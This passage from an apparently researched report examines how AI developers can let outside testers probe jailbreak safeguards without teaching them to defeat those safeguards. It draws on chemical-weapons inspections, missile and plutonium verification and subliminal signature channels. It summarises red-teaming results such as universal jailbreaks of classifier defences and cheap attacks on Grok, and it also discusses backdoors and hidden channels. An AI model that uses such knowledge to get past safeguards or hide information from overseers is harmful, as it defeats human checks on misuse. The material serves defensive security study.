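One safeguard for downloadable models that doesn't depend on secrecy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on models of proteins, but that further training by a user might undo it. An attacker who has the removed data can teach it to the model.

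Retraining a classifier is probably the closest equivalent to changing a cipher key. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate the classifiers' training examples. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can edit the list and train a new classifier. Changing a cipher key makes the old key useless, but an old jailbreak may well still work after retraining, because the new classifier has learned much the same task as the old one. The developer therefore has to test old jailbreaks against the new classifier.

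### How well AI safeguards have held up

AISI published the first edition of its survey in December 2025 and had not listed a newer one by late November 2026. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The report also helps explain the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described. The testers broke the earlier model with a method that was already public, but they had to invent their own for the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend best. Davies gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, and AISI thinks the difference comes mostly from how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

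In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 by the time it launched in June.

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 let a large, unvetted crowd attack its classifiers, and a few participants got past them within a week. Anthropic had first run a bounty programme in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week and invited anyone to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had over 300,000 chats with it and spent roughly 3,700 hours. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants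 got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic made the challenge easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers in response. Still, the participants broke a system that Anthropic had designed specifically to stop universal jailbreaks in less than a week.

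Anthropic kept testing new versions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
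| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on a small number of flaws. If the final version were no better than the earlier generation, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Even this calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one skilled person may find several flaws. Anthropic did at least make the final version much cheaper to run than the earlier generation, with no sign that it was weaker.

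A jailbreak that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right. When they disguised the questions and answers in the ways that two known jailbreaks require, it got 32% right with one and 49% with the other. Ciphers are different, because someone who steals the key can read the message perfectly.

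### Should developers keep the details secret?

A safeguard without a key is secure only until attackers find its weak points, and knowing the design helps them search. Anthropic found that government testers did better with inside information, and AISI agrees that unpublished tools and details of the safeguards helped it. Secrecy also makes attackers easier to catch, because without knowing where to look they may have to send thousands of suspicious requests instead of a few, and the developer may notice and close the account. Even governments, which have good reason to design ciphers that would stay secure if exposed, often keep the designs secret as an extra precaution.

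But secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws, and it lets a weak safeguard pass for a strong one. Attackers often don't need to know how a safeguard works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area FAR.AI tested. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. Other developers were already using, and had publicly described, defences against every weakness FAR.AI found. Keeping Grok's safeguards secret would not have protected it from these attacks, but copying the published defences might have.

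Both arguments seem right about different information. Other developers can learn from a published design and from test results, and a good design should remain secure after publication. Unpatched jailbreaks and the current thresholds are mainly useful to attackers. FAR.AI itself published its results but held some attacks back. Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack on their earlier classifiers in the same paper as the design intended to stop them. This is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, because the developer can make most of the remaining secrets obsolete by changing the system.

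### Partial remedies

A developer can change some of its safeguard's parameters after a test. If it retrains the classifier and moves the thresholds, the scores that testers remember will no longer be accurate. Thresholds can move only so far, because a stricter one blocks more legitimate requests and a looser one lets more harmful requests through. Testers can also still try their general methods on the new version.

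Layered defences make any single piece of knowledge less useful to an attacker. Anthropic says no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic instead tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, since two classifiers that miss the same attacks are little better than one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did, and that combining them blocked more attacks than either alone. But a tester who can attack the layers one at a time has an easier job than an outsider who faces them all at once. Anthropic let government testers develop attacks on unprotected models first, then refine them against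 increasingly strong protection. This finds flaws efficiently, but it also teaches testers how to get past each layer.

After a repair, a new team should test the system again. The people who found the flaw can check that their own attack no longer works, but they may keep looking in the same places. For example, participants in the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage system made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got full answers to every question. Experts from outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

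## Limiting what a tester can see

AI developers can't yet build a safeguard that withstands someone who knows everything about it, so they have good reason to limit what testers learn. But testers who see less find fewer flaws. Diplomats faced the same trade-off when they negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members have one another's sites inspected.

### Managed access

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any place at any time, with no right of refusal. The treaty that followed, the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets any member that suspects a violation at a site in another member's territory request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The host must let the inspectors in but may limit what they see. Diplomats call this managed access, and it lets inspectors answer the agreed question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

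The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows a host to clear papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment. The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all, which the treaty calls random selective access. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may choose five. The host keeps the other 15 closed but can't know beforehand which 15 they will be. If the host has hidden something in one building and the inspectors have no idea which, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If the illegal work takes up three buildings, their chance of entering at least one of them is about 60%.

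A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must report how much access they got, so a host that hides a lot will look suspicious. They must also start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, though they will still remember what they saw.

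### One inspection, step by step

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case in which the United States suspects that a 700-acre chemical complex in another country is making weapons. The evidence comes from a doctor who met a worker from the plant, an intercepted phone call between two managers, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

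The United States delivers its inspection request at 7:45 on a Monday morning, naming the site, the airport where the inspectors will land, the suspected violations and an American observer who will go with them. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, and neither country may join the discussion. The council lets it go ahead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, wants to send 30 people, none of whom may be a citizen of either country. Two airlines fly there daily, but each has room for only ten inspectors per flight, so the team can't all arrive on the same day.

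For a site that the host has never declared, like this one, the treaty then sets these deadlines:

| Hours after the inspectors land | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested boundary or proposed another that encloses it |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | Given the inspectors access to the site |

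At the site, the host briefs the inspectors and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The host later sees a draft of the report and can ask the inspectors to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

The host may learn which site the inspectors want to visit only 12 hours before they land, but it can wait up to five days after learning this before letting them in. During the wait, inspectors may check trucks leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. These rules may be acceptable for a chemical plant, since reactors are hard to move and chemicals leave traces. An AI company could delete records in minutes, and an employee could carry out a copy of a model in a pocket. An AI treaty with the same timetable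 would need a way to preserve records before the host learned of the visit.

Britain has tested managed access at its own government sites. According to Tucker, it concluded that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the host prepares carefully. It also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful. These trials used teams of about ten, and the hosts knew that the inspectors weren't looking for a violation.

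### Why no state has requested one

As of July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States with suspicions have asked for special missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. So the best-known rules for limiting what an inspector can see have never been used on a host with something to hide.

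States did suspect each other of violating the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker says three things influence whether a state requests an inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. In the fictional case, the request might have helped the host identify the worker who talked to the doctor.

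The limits on access may also make an inspection look pointless. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asks why the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites in April 2018 instead of requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, under a separate arrangement. Syria postponed the first visit for security reasons, so it took place more than five weeks after Syria was notified. The inspectors didn't see every area on that visit. The last two inspections before the strikes found nothing wrong.

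According to Greengarden, the centre may have stored chlorine, which was used in most of Syria's chemical attacks. Chlorine has many ordinary uses and isn't on the treaty's lists, so if a host restricted sample analysis to listed chemicals, as managed access allows, the analysis would miss it. An AI tester who may ask only a fixed set of questions would likewise miss dangers that nobody listed.

Routine inspections of declared sites have gone better. The Arms Control Association counted 524 inspections at industrial facilities by February 2004, apparently without significant problems. This suggests that companies can tolerate inspectors when both sides know in advance what the visit will cover.

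Attempts to set up similar inspections for biological weapons failed in 2001. A 1972 treaty banned these weapons but had no inspections. Wingfield and Coyne, in *Enforcement of the Proposed Biological Warfare Convention Inspection Protocol*, describe a proposed system resembling the one for chemical weapons. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and defence secrets and would still be unlikely to catch a violator. Stricter limits on the inspectors would have protected secrets better but made violators even harder to catch.

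### An X-ray machine at a missile factory

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to make the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore monitored the factory's gate. They planned to X-ray departing rail cars with a large machine called CargoScan to check that they carried no banned missiles.

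The two governments signed an agreement authorising the equipment and procedures in December 1989. But in late February 1990, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected to storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. The American commander replied that the treaty and the new agreement allowed all of it. The Soviets disagreed, and delegations from both capitals flew to Votkinsk.

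In March a missile left the factory while the two sides were still arguing about whether CargoScan was ready for use. Lifflander (2015), writing in *The Moscow Times*, calls this a rare low point in the treaty's history. The governments later settled the dispute, and CargoScan went into service.

The objection to tape suggests that Soviet officials worried that the images would reveal more than the treaty required, although they may also have wanted to delay the machine. The inspectors needed to know only whether a missile was banned, and an X-ray image shows much more. An inspector watching a screen will remember a rough shape, but could take a recording home and measure it. Engineers later designed information barriers, which show the inspector only a yes or no.

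The same issue arises when AI testers keep transcripts or classifier scores. The Votkinsk dispute began two months after the parties had agreed on procedures in writing, so a developer and a tester would benefit from agreeing on exactly what the tester may record and trying out the arrangement before a release depends on it.

### Source code in a viewing room

In October 2017 Reuters reported that the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian firm, Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, software the Pentagon was using to alert security staff to possible attacks on its network. Russia required the review before HPE could sell ArcSight to the Russian public sector, and Echelon carried it out for a Russian defence agency.

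HPE said that it supervised such reviews at a centre outside Russia and that no code left the premises. Reuters found no evidence that the review had led to a cyberattack. But former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could have helped Russia find weaknesses in ArcSight that attackers might use to avoid detection. Echelon's head said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

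A supervised viewing room stops a reviewer from copying code. It also makes it harder for the reviewer to search the code with their own tools, or to return to it years later when a new kind of attack becomes known. Nobody could memorise a large program, but a reviewer can still remember a flaw, which is often a single mistake that fits in a sentence. Echelon's staff, for example, could have remembered where to attack ArcSight after reviewing it.

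A viewing room can protect the weights of a leading AI model well, because these numbers, which store what the model has learned, are far too large a set to memorise. But it does little to protect a safeguard, since a jailbreak may be a few lines of text or just an idea. Even a vague memory may now be enough for a reviewer with an AI model to find the flaw again, as the team at Chainguard did with the PHP bugs.

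The review gave HPE access to a market, but the Pentagon bore much of the risk. According to Reuters, HPE had not told the agency that runs the military's networks about the review. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because they decide what testers see but would suffer only part of the harm if testers misused what they saw.

### How much of a model a tester can see

AI developers can control access more finely than a factory can, because testers usually reach a model through the developer's own servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three levels:

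- With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, a tester also sees some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, or how a classifier responded to a request. The tester may also be able to train the model further on chosen examples.
- With white-box access, a tester can read and change the model's internal values and examine the classifiers directly. The tester can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result and so which changes bring an attack closer to working.

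These levels are a poor guide to how dangerous access is. The paper counts both helpful-only models and the ability to switch classifiers off as black-box access. A tester with a helpful-only model can't see its internal workings but could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer testers to work at the developer's site, but consider this unfeasible for now.

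Developers can use the other parts of managed access too. Removing sensitive passages from a document is a kind of shroud. A developer with 1,000 internal test reports could let the tester choose 50 to read. If it refuses to show something, it can offer some other assurance. OpenAI, for instance, told METR, a non-profit that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is weaker than lifting part of a shroud, because METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

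### RUSI's framework for outside testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that there is no agreed minimum of access for outside testers. There is also no common list of the risks, which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to supply in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts. Google, which develops models itself, supported the project.

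The framework has seven categories of risk:

- model theft, or obtaining a working copy;
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden weakness;
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, when someone steals a tester's password or other login details; and
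- access persistence, when a tester's access stays open after the agreed period.

Hurel and colleagues then set different kinds of access against these risks in a matrix and rate most of the combinations low, medium or high. These are some of their ratings:

| What the tester can do | Jailbreak | Model theft | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read replies | High | Medium | Low |
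| Read the model's internals | Medium | High | High |
| Change the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Medium | Not rated | High |

Overall, they consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, and sending requests one of the least dangerous. But they give sending requests the top rating for jailbreaks, because that is how people usually jailbreak a model. Giving testers only black-box access protects a model from theft much better than it protects the safeguards from the testers.

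The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. It doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain. So the medium rating for reading internals doesn't mean a tester who can read them learns less about jailbreaks than one who can't.

The framework suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To guard against jailbreaks, a developer can keep any retraining of the model inside an isolated environment, limit red-teaming to a fixed period and have testers agree to report flaws responsibly. To protect against theft, it can keep the weights in secure hardware, log each session and require testers to destroy their data afterwards. To limit access persistence, it can make accounts expire automatically and check for dormant ones.

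Some of these controls would have prevented known accidents. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers, the researchers could have tested the model without being able to leak it.

"Access persistence" refers only to access left open, not to knowledge that testers retain. The closest thing to a control on what testers remember is to keep them from learning it, for example by giving each person only the information their task requires.

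The framework also leaves out government testers, who have had some of the deepest access to safeguards. Some of its controls would work less well on them. A company would find it much harder to enforce a data-destruction clause against an intelligence agency than against a testing firm, which it can sue for breach of contract.

### What less access costs

Researchers who want deeper access argue that black-box testing, which gives testers no view of a model's internals, misses too much. Tlaie and Farrell compare such testing to doing biology without a microscope. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests and, without seeing the internals, has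 little idea which ones to try.

The length of a tester's access also matters. Outside testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. Short access also gives a future adversary less time to study the system, but an adversary can keep thinking about it after access ends, when an honest tester has to write the report.

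The simple model described earlier can show when limits are worthwhile. This example keeps the model's favourable numbers, a 30% chance of discovery by attackers and an 80% chance of repair. Suppose that testers with full access report ten flaws and, for each one, could later find two more using their knowledge of the design. With limited access, they report only four flaws and could later find an average of 0.2 more for each. The table gives the expected benefit of testing, where 1 is the loss from one successful attack.

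| Chance that a tester misuses what they know | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Full access is better than limited access until the chance of misuse reaches about 7%. Above about 11%, full access does more harm than not testing at all, while limited access is still useful. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever deep access reveals much more than testers report. A developer that fixes most flaws should therefore give a lot of access to testers it has good reason to trust and much less to the rest. Giving everyone the same moderate access would waste the trusted testers' skill and still risk misuse by the others.

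### Dividing a system among teams

A developer could also divide the system among testers, so that together they examine all of it but no single tester sees the whole. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a similar arrangement through its rule about admitting individual inspectors to part of a site, and Hurel and colleagues recommend splitting systems into compartments.

Suppose a safeguard consists of the model's trained refusals, a classifier and monitoring for suspicious accounts. One team tests the model with the classifier switched off, another tests the classifier alone, and a third tries to evade the monitoring. A member of the first team who turns against the developer knows how to get past the refusals but not the other two layers. They can still open an ordinary account and attack those layers from outside, so dividing the system among teams slows them down but doesn't stop them.

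The main drawback of showing each tester only one part of the system is that nobody looks for flaws in how the parts work together. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Some attacks got the model to write replies that looked harmless unless read with the request. A team testing only the reply classifier could easily have concluded that it was working properly. Anthropic's later versions avoid this by reading the request and reply together.

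Overlapping teams can catch more of these flaws. A system with six parts has 15 pairs of parts, and a flaw could arise between any two. If three teams take two parts each, they examine three pairs and miss 12. But six teams with three parts each can cover all 15 pairs, for example like this:

| Team | Parts it sees |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 3, 4, 6 |
| E | 1, 5, 6 |
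| F | 2, 5, 6 |

No team sees more than half of the system, and no two teams together see all of it. But three teams instead of one now know each part, so each part is more likely to leak. The developer also has to pay for twice as many teams. And some flaws appear only when three parts interact, but these teams examine only six of the 20 possible groups of three.

Someone therefore still has to test the complete system. A developer can use its own staff or a few outsiders it especially trusts, but those people will then know the most about how to defeat the system. Replacing them regularly would limit how much each person learns, but some skill would be lost. Chemical weapons inspectors at the OPCW serve for at most seven years, and the organisation says this makes it hard to keep the expertise it needs for difficult missions. In November 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors.

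## Verification equipment that two rivals must both trust

Shrouds and locked doors control what inspectors see, but inspectors need an instrument to answer many treaty questions. They cannot tell by looking at a sealed container whether it holds weapons plutonium, or by walking through a data centre whether its computers are training a forbidden AI model. If the inspector and the host serve rival states, the inspector has reason to fear that the host has rigged the instrument to give false answers, and the host has reason to fear that the inspector has rigged it to leak secrets.

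Either side could tamper with the instrument while testing it in private, so the other side will want to check it again. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) expect both sides to insist on making the last private inspection, but only one side can.

### Authentication and certification

The inspector has to authenticate the instrument, which means gaining confidence that its readings are accurate and that nobody has altered it. The host has to certify that it is safe to use and doesn't reveal secrets. MacArthur and colleagues found that the two tasks require nearly the same design. The instrument should be simple and modular, with complete documentation and no "black boxes", meaning parts that only one side understands.

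Testing an instrument on known samples is not enough to authenticate it. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of hidden switches that make equipment work correctly during tests but give altered results in real use. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, so that the seller can't prepare special ones, and using X-rays and microscopes to compare them with a trusted copy. The host also has to look for subtle information leaks. For example, if an instrument finishes a measurement sooner than usual, an inspector with a watch can infer that the source inside the container is strong.

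Buying ordinary commercial equipment isn't enough to establish trust between rivals. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz treats equipment as supplied by whoever last had sole control of it, even if it came from a shop. Brotz suggests checking custom equipment at each stage of its development. The parties first agree on a list of functions, then compare the circuit diagram with the list, the board layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. At each stage they check whether the equipment does everything on the list and nothing else. Showing that it does nothing else is much harder, and Brotz says that many of the tools for these comparisons are still being researched or don't exist.

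### How an information barrier works

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began the Trilateral Initiative. The aim was to let the IAEA monitor material from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons were made. According to Shea and Rockwood in *Nuclear Disarmament*, the initiative had produced a model agreement by the time it ended in 2002.

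Weapons plutonium is mostly the isotope plutonium-239, with a little plutonium-240. The exact proportions and the mass can be secret, so the three parties chose three yes-or-no questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

An information barrier lets an instrument answer such questions without showing the measurements behind the answers. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design:

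1. The host puts the sealed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors count neutrons and measure the energies of gamma rays.
2. A simple computer calculates the isotope ratio and the mass. It has no hard drive, and it keeps the measurements in memory that goes blank when the power is off.
3. The computer compares the results with the thresholds.
4. A one-way connection carries a yes or no for each question to a display outside the barrier.
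5. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

Metal shielding blocks radio signals in both directions. A signal going in could operate a hidden switch, and one coming out could carry secrets to the inspector.

The operators of CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, could remember the shapes they saw on a screen. An information barrier hides the measurements and shows inspectors only three answers about the plutonium. Because the secrets exist only in the measurements, the instrument's design can be public, and inspectors can report all of it to their government without revealing anything more about the plutonium.

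A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose the inspector knows that a container holds at most 8 kilograms and can set any mass threshold. They could ask whether the mass is above 4 kilograms, then above 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. After ten answers they would know the mass to within 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

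The instrument has an open mode for samples that aren't secret, in which the inspector can see all the data. Langner and colleagues kept the security controls separate from the measuring equipment, so the measuring computer receives no signal about which mode is on. This makes it hard to build a hidden switch that activates only in secret mode, although a dishonest host could still program the computer to recognise the radiation of the samples used in tests.

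American scientists built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secret mode, when nobody could see diagnostic data, and the scientists spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes. The inspector would then need assurance that the host couldn't use the display's connection to tamper with the instrument.

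### The demonstration at Sarov

Russia's nuclear weapons institute at Sarov built its own version under a contract with American laboratories. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, describe three days of tests there in June 2009, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. The instrument gave the right answers for these plutonium samples:

| Sample | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
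|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The instrument also correctly assessed a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. The Russian team then opened a door during a secret measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the instrument shut down as it should.

The American observers saw none of this directly. They sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the tests by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes the precautions they took because the video could have been staged or recorded earlier. Every day they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They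 telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which sample the team would measure next, and asked for a calibration with an empty container, which failed as it should.

This is good evidence that the observers saw that day's tests, but from a conference room they couldn't open the instrument and look for a hidden switch. They also relied on Russian laboratories for the samples. Americans had analysed data from earlier measurements of the plutonium, but a Russian institute had made them. The Americans also gained some confidence from the years of joint work before the demonstration, when the two sides wrote the specifications together and the Americans followed the design closely. Thron and colleagues don't expect authentication to give complete certainty, and rely on many such measures together.

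### Britain and Norway design one together

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify another state's disarmament. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that their engineers agreed on one design for an information barrier and that each country built a copy. The instrument shows a green or red light and immediately deletes its data. Before use, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module and can take the removed one away to examine. After use, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data.

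Britain and Norway tried both copies in June 2009 in a mock dismantling of a bomb in Norway, using radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. Both copies worked, but the host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the exercise skipped the hardest part, which was authenticating that equipment.

An exercise in Britain in 2010 showed how much inspectors need to know about a weapon's container and the building around it. The host wouldn't explain how the containers were built or give the inspectors plans of the building. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the seals and the radiation detector would work on such a container, or whether something in the building could fool the detector, so they never settled on a way to inspect.

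In 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. They also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in low-level code close to what the processor runs, to see which version was easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still calls the instrument a research tool and predicts serious difficulties in using it for real inspections.

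Kütt and Glaser (2019) note in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, blames complexity. He told Princeton Engineering (2019) that people keep adding features until nobody fully understands the device. He and Kütt built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Apple computers and arcade games. Glaser thinks the chip is so simple and well understood that nobody could hide a backdoor in it. That may be true of the processor, but the inspector would still have to authenticate the radiation detector and the software.

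### Secrets hidden in a signature

A rigged instrument can leak secrets even if the host reads everything it sends. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces this discovery to a plan the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles were in 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

Sensors at the silos would send messages with digital signatures, which are attached numbers that prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The Soviet Union had to be able to check the signatures, and the United States had to be unable to forge them, so that it could not send false reports.

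Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, realised that the signatures could also carry a hidden message through what he called a subliminal channel. Some signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same text, and whoever designs the signing device can have it choose among them according to a code. The host sees a normal report with a valid signature, while a recipient who knows the code can also read the hidden message.

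A channel of this kind can do damage with very little capacity. Ten bits can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, enough to label each of 1,000 silos. If a sensor hid ten bits in its signature, a report that a missile was present could also reveal which silo held it. The Soviet Union could then have aimed only at the silos with missiles in them. A sensor that hid only one bit per message would need ten messages to send the same information.

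The hidden message uses up part of the signature's protection against forgery. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that a signature with r bits of protection has r − l left if it hides l bits. For example, a random guess has about one chance in a billion of forging a signature with 30 bits of protection. If the device hides ten bits, the chance rises to about one in a million, which is still too small for anyone to notice a problem in ordinary use. Simmons also showed that detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher that the signature depends on.

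The host can close this channel by requiring a signing method that allows only one valid signature for each message. But a device could also hide information in the exact timing of its messages, so certification has to cover how the device works as well as what it sends.

### Choosing units at random

Random selection partly solves the problem of the last inspection. In the procedure MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several finished copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes one or more others home to examine. The two sides test the chosen copy together before using it. This procedure lets the host privately check the copy in use and the inspector privately check others that should be identical to it.

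Suppose the host supplies ten units, two of them rigged, and the inspector dismantles four chosen at random. There are C(10,4) = 210 ways to choose four units from ten, and C(8,4) = 70 of these contain only unrigged units. The chance of catching at least one rigged unit is therefore 1 − 70/210, or two thirds.

The host benefits from cheating only if the inspector finds no rigging and a rigged unit is then chosen for use. The inspector has a 1/3 chance of finding nothing. In that case, two of the remaining six units are rigged, so a random pick has a 1/3 chance of selecting one. The cheat therefore works with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. The table shows the result for other numbers of rigged units, assuming that dismantling always reveals the rigging.

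| Rigged units out of ten | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that a rigged unit goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |

A cheating host does best with two, and even then it is six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If exposure would wreck a treaty the host values, these odds should deter it from cheating.

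The inspector must not return the dismantled units for use. Dismantling often destroys a unit, and even an intact one has been under the inspector's sole control, so the host would have to assume the inspector had added something to it. Once a unit has measured a secret item, the host won't let the inspector take it home, because traces of the measurement might remain, so the inspector never gets to dismantle the unit that made the measurement. Both sides also have to guard the chosen unit until the inspection, because the random choice would be pointless if the host could swap the unit.

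Random selection exposes tampering only if the rigged units differ from the rest. If the host has hidden a flaw in the shared design, all ten units have it, and the inspector can dismantle four without finding a difference between them. The two fixed points in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG were a weakness of this kind.

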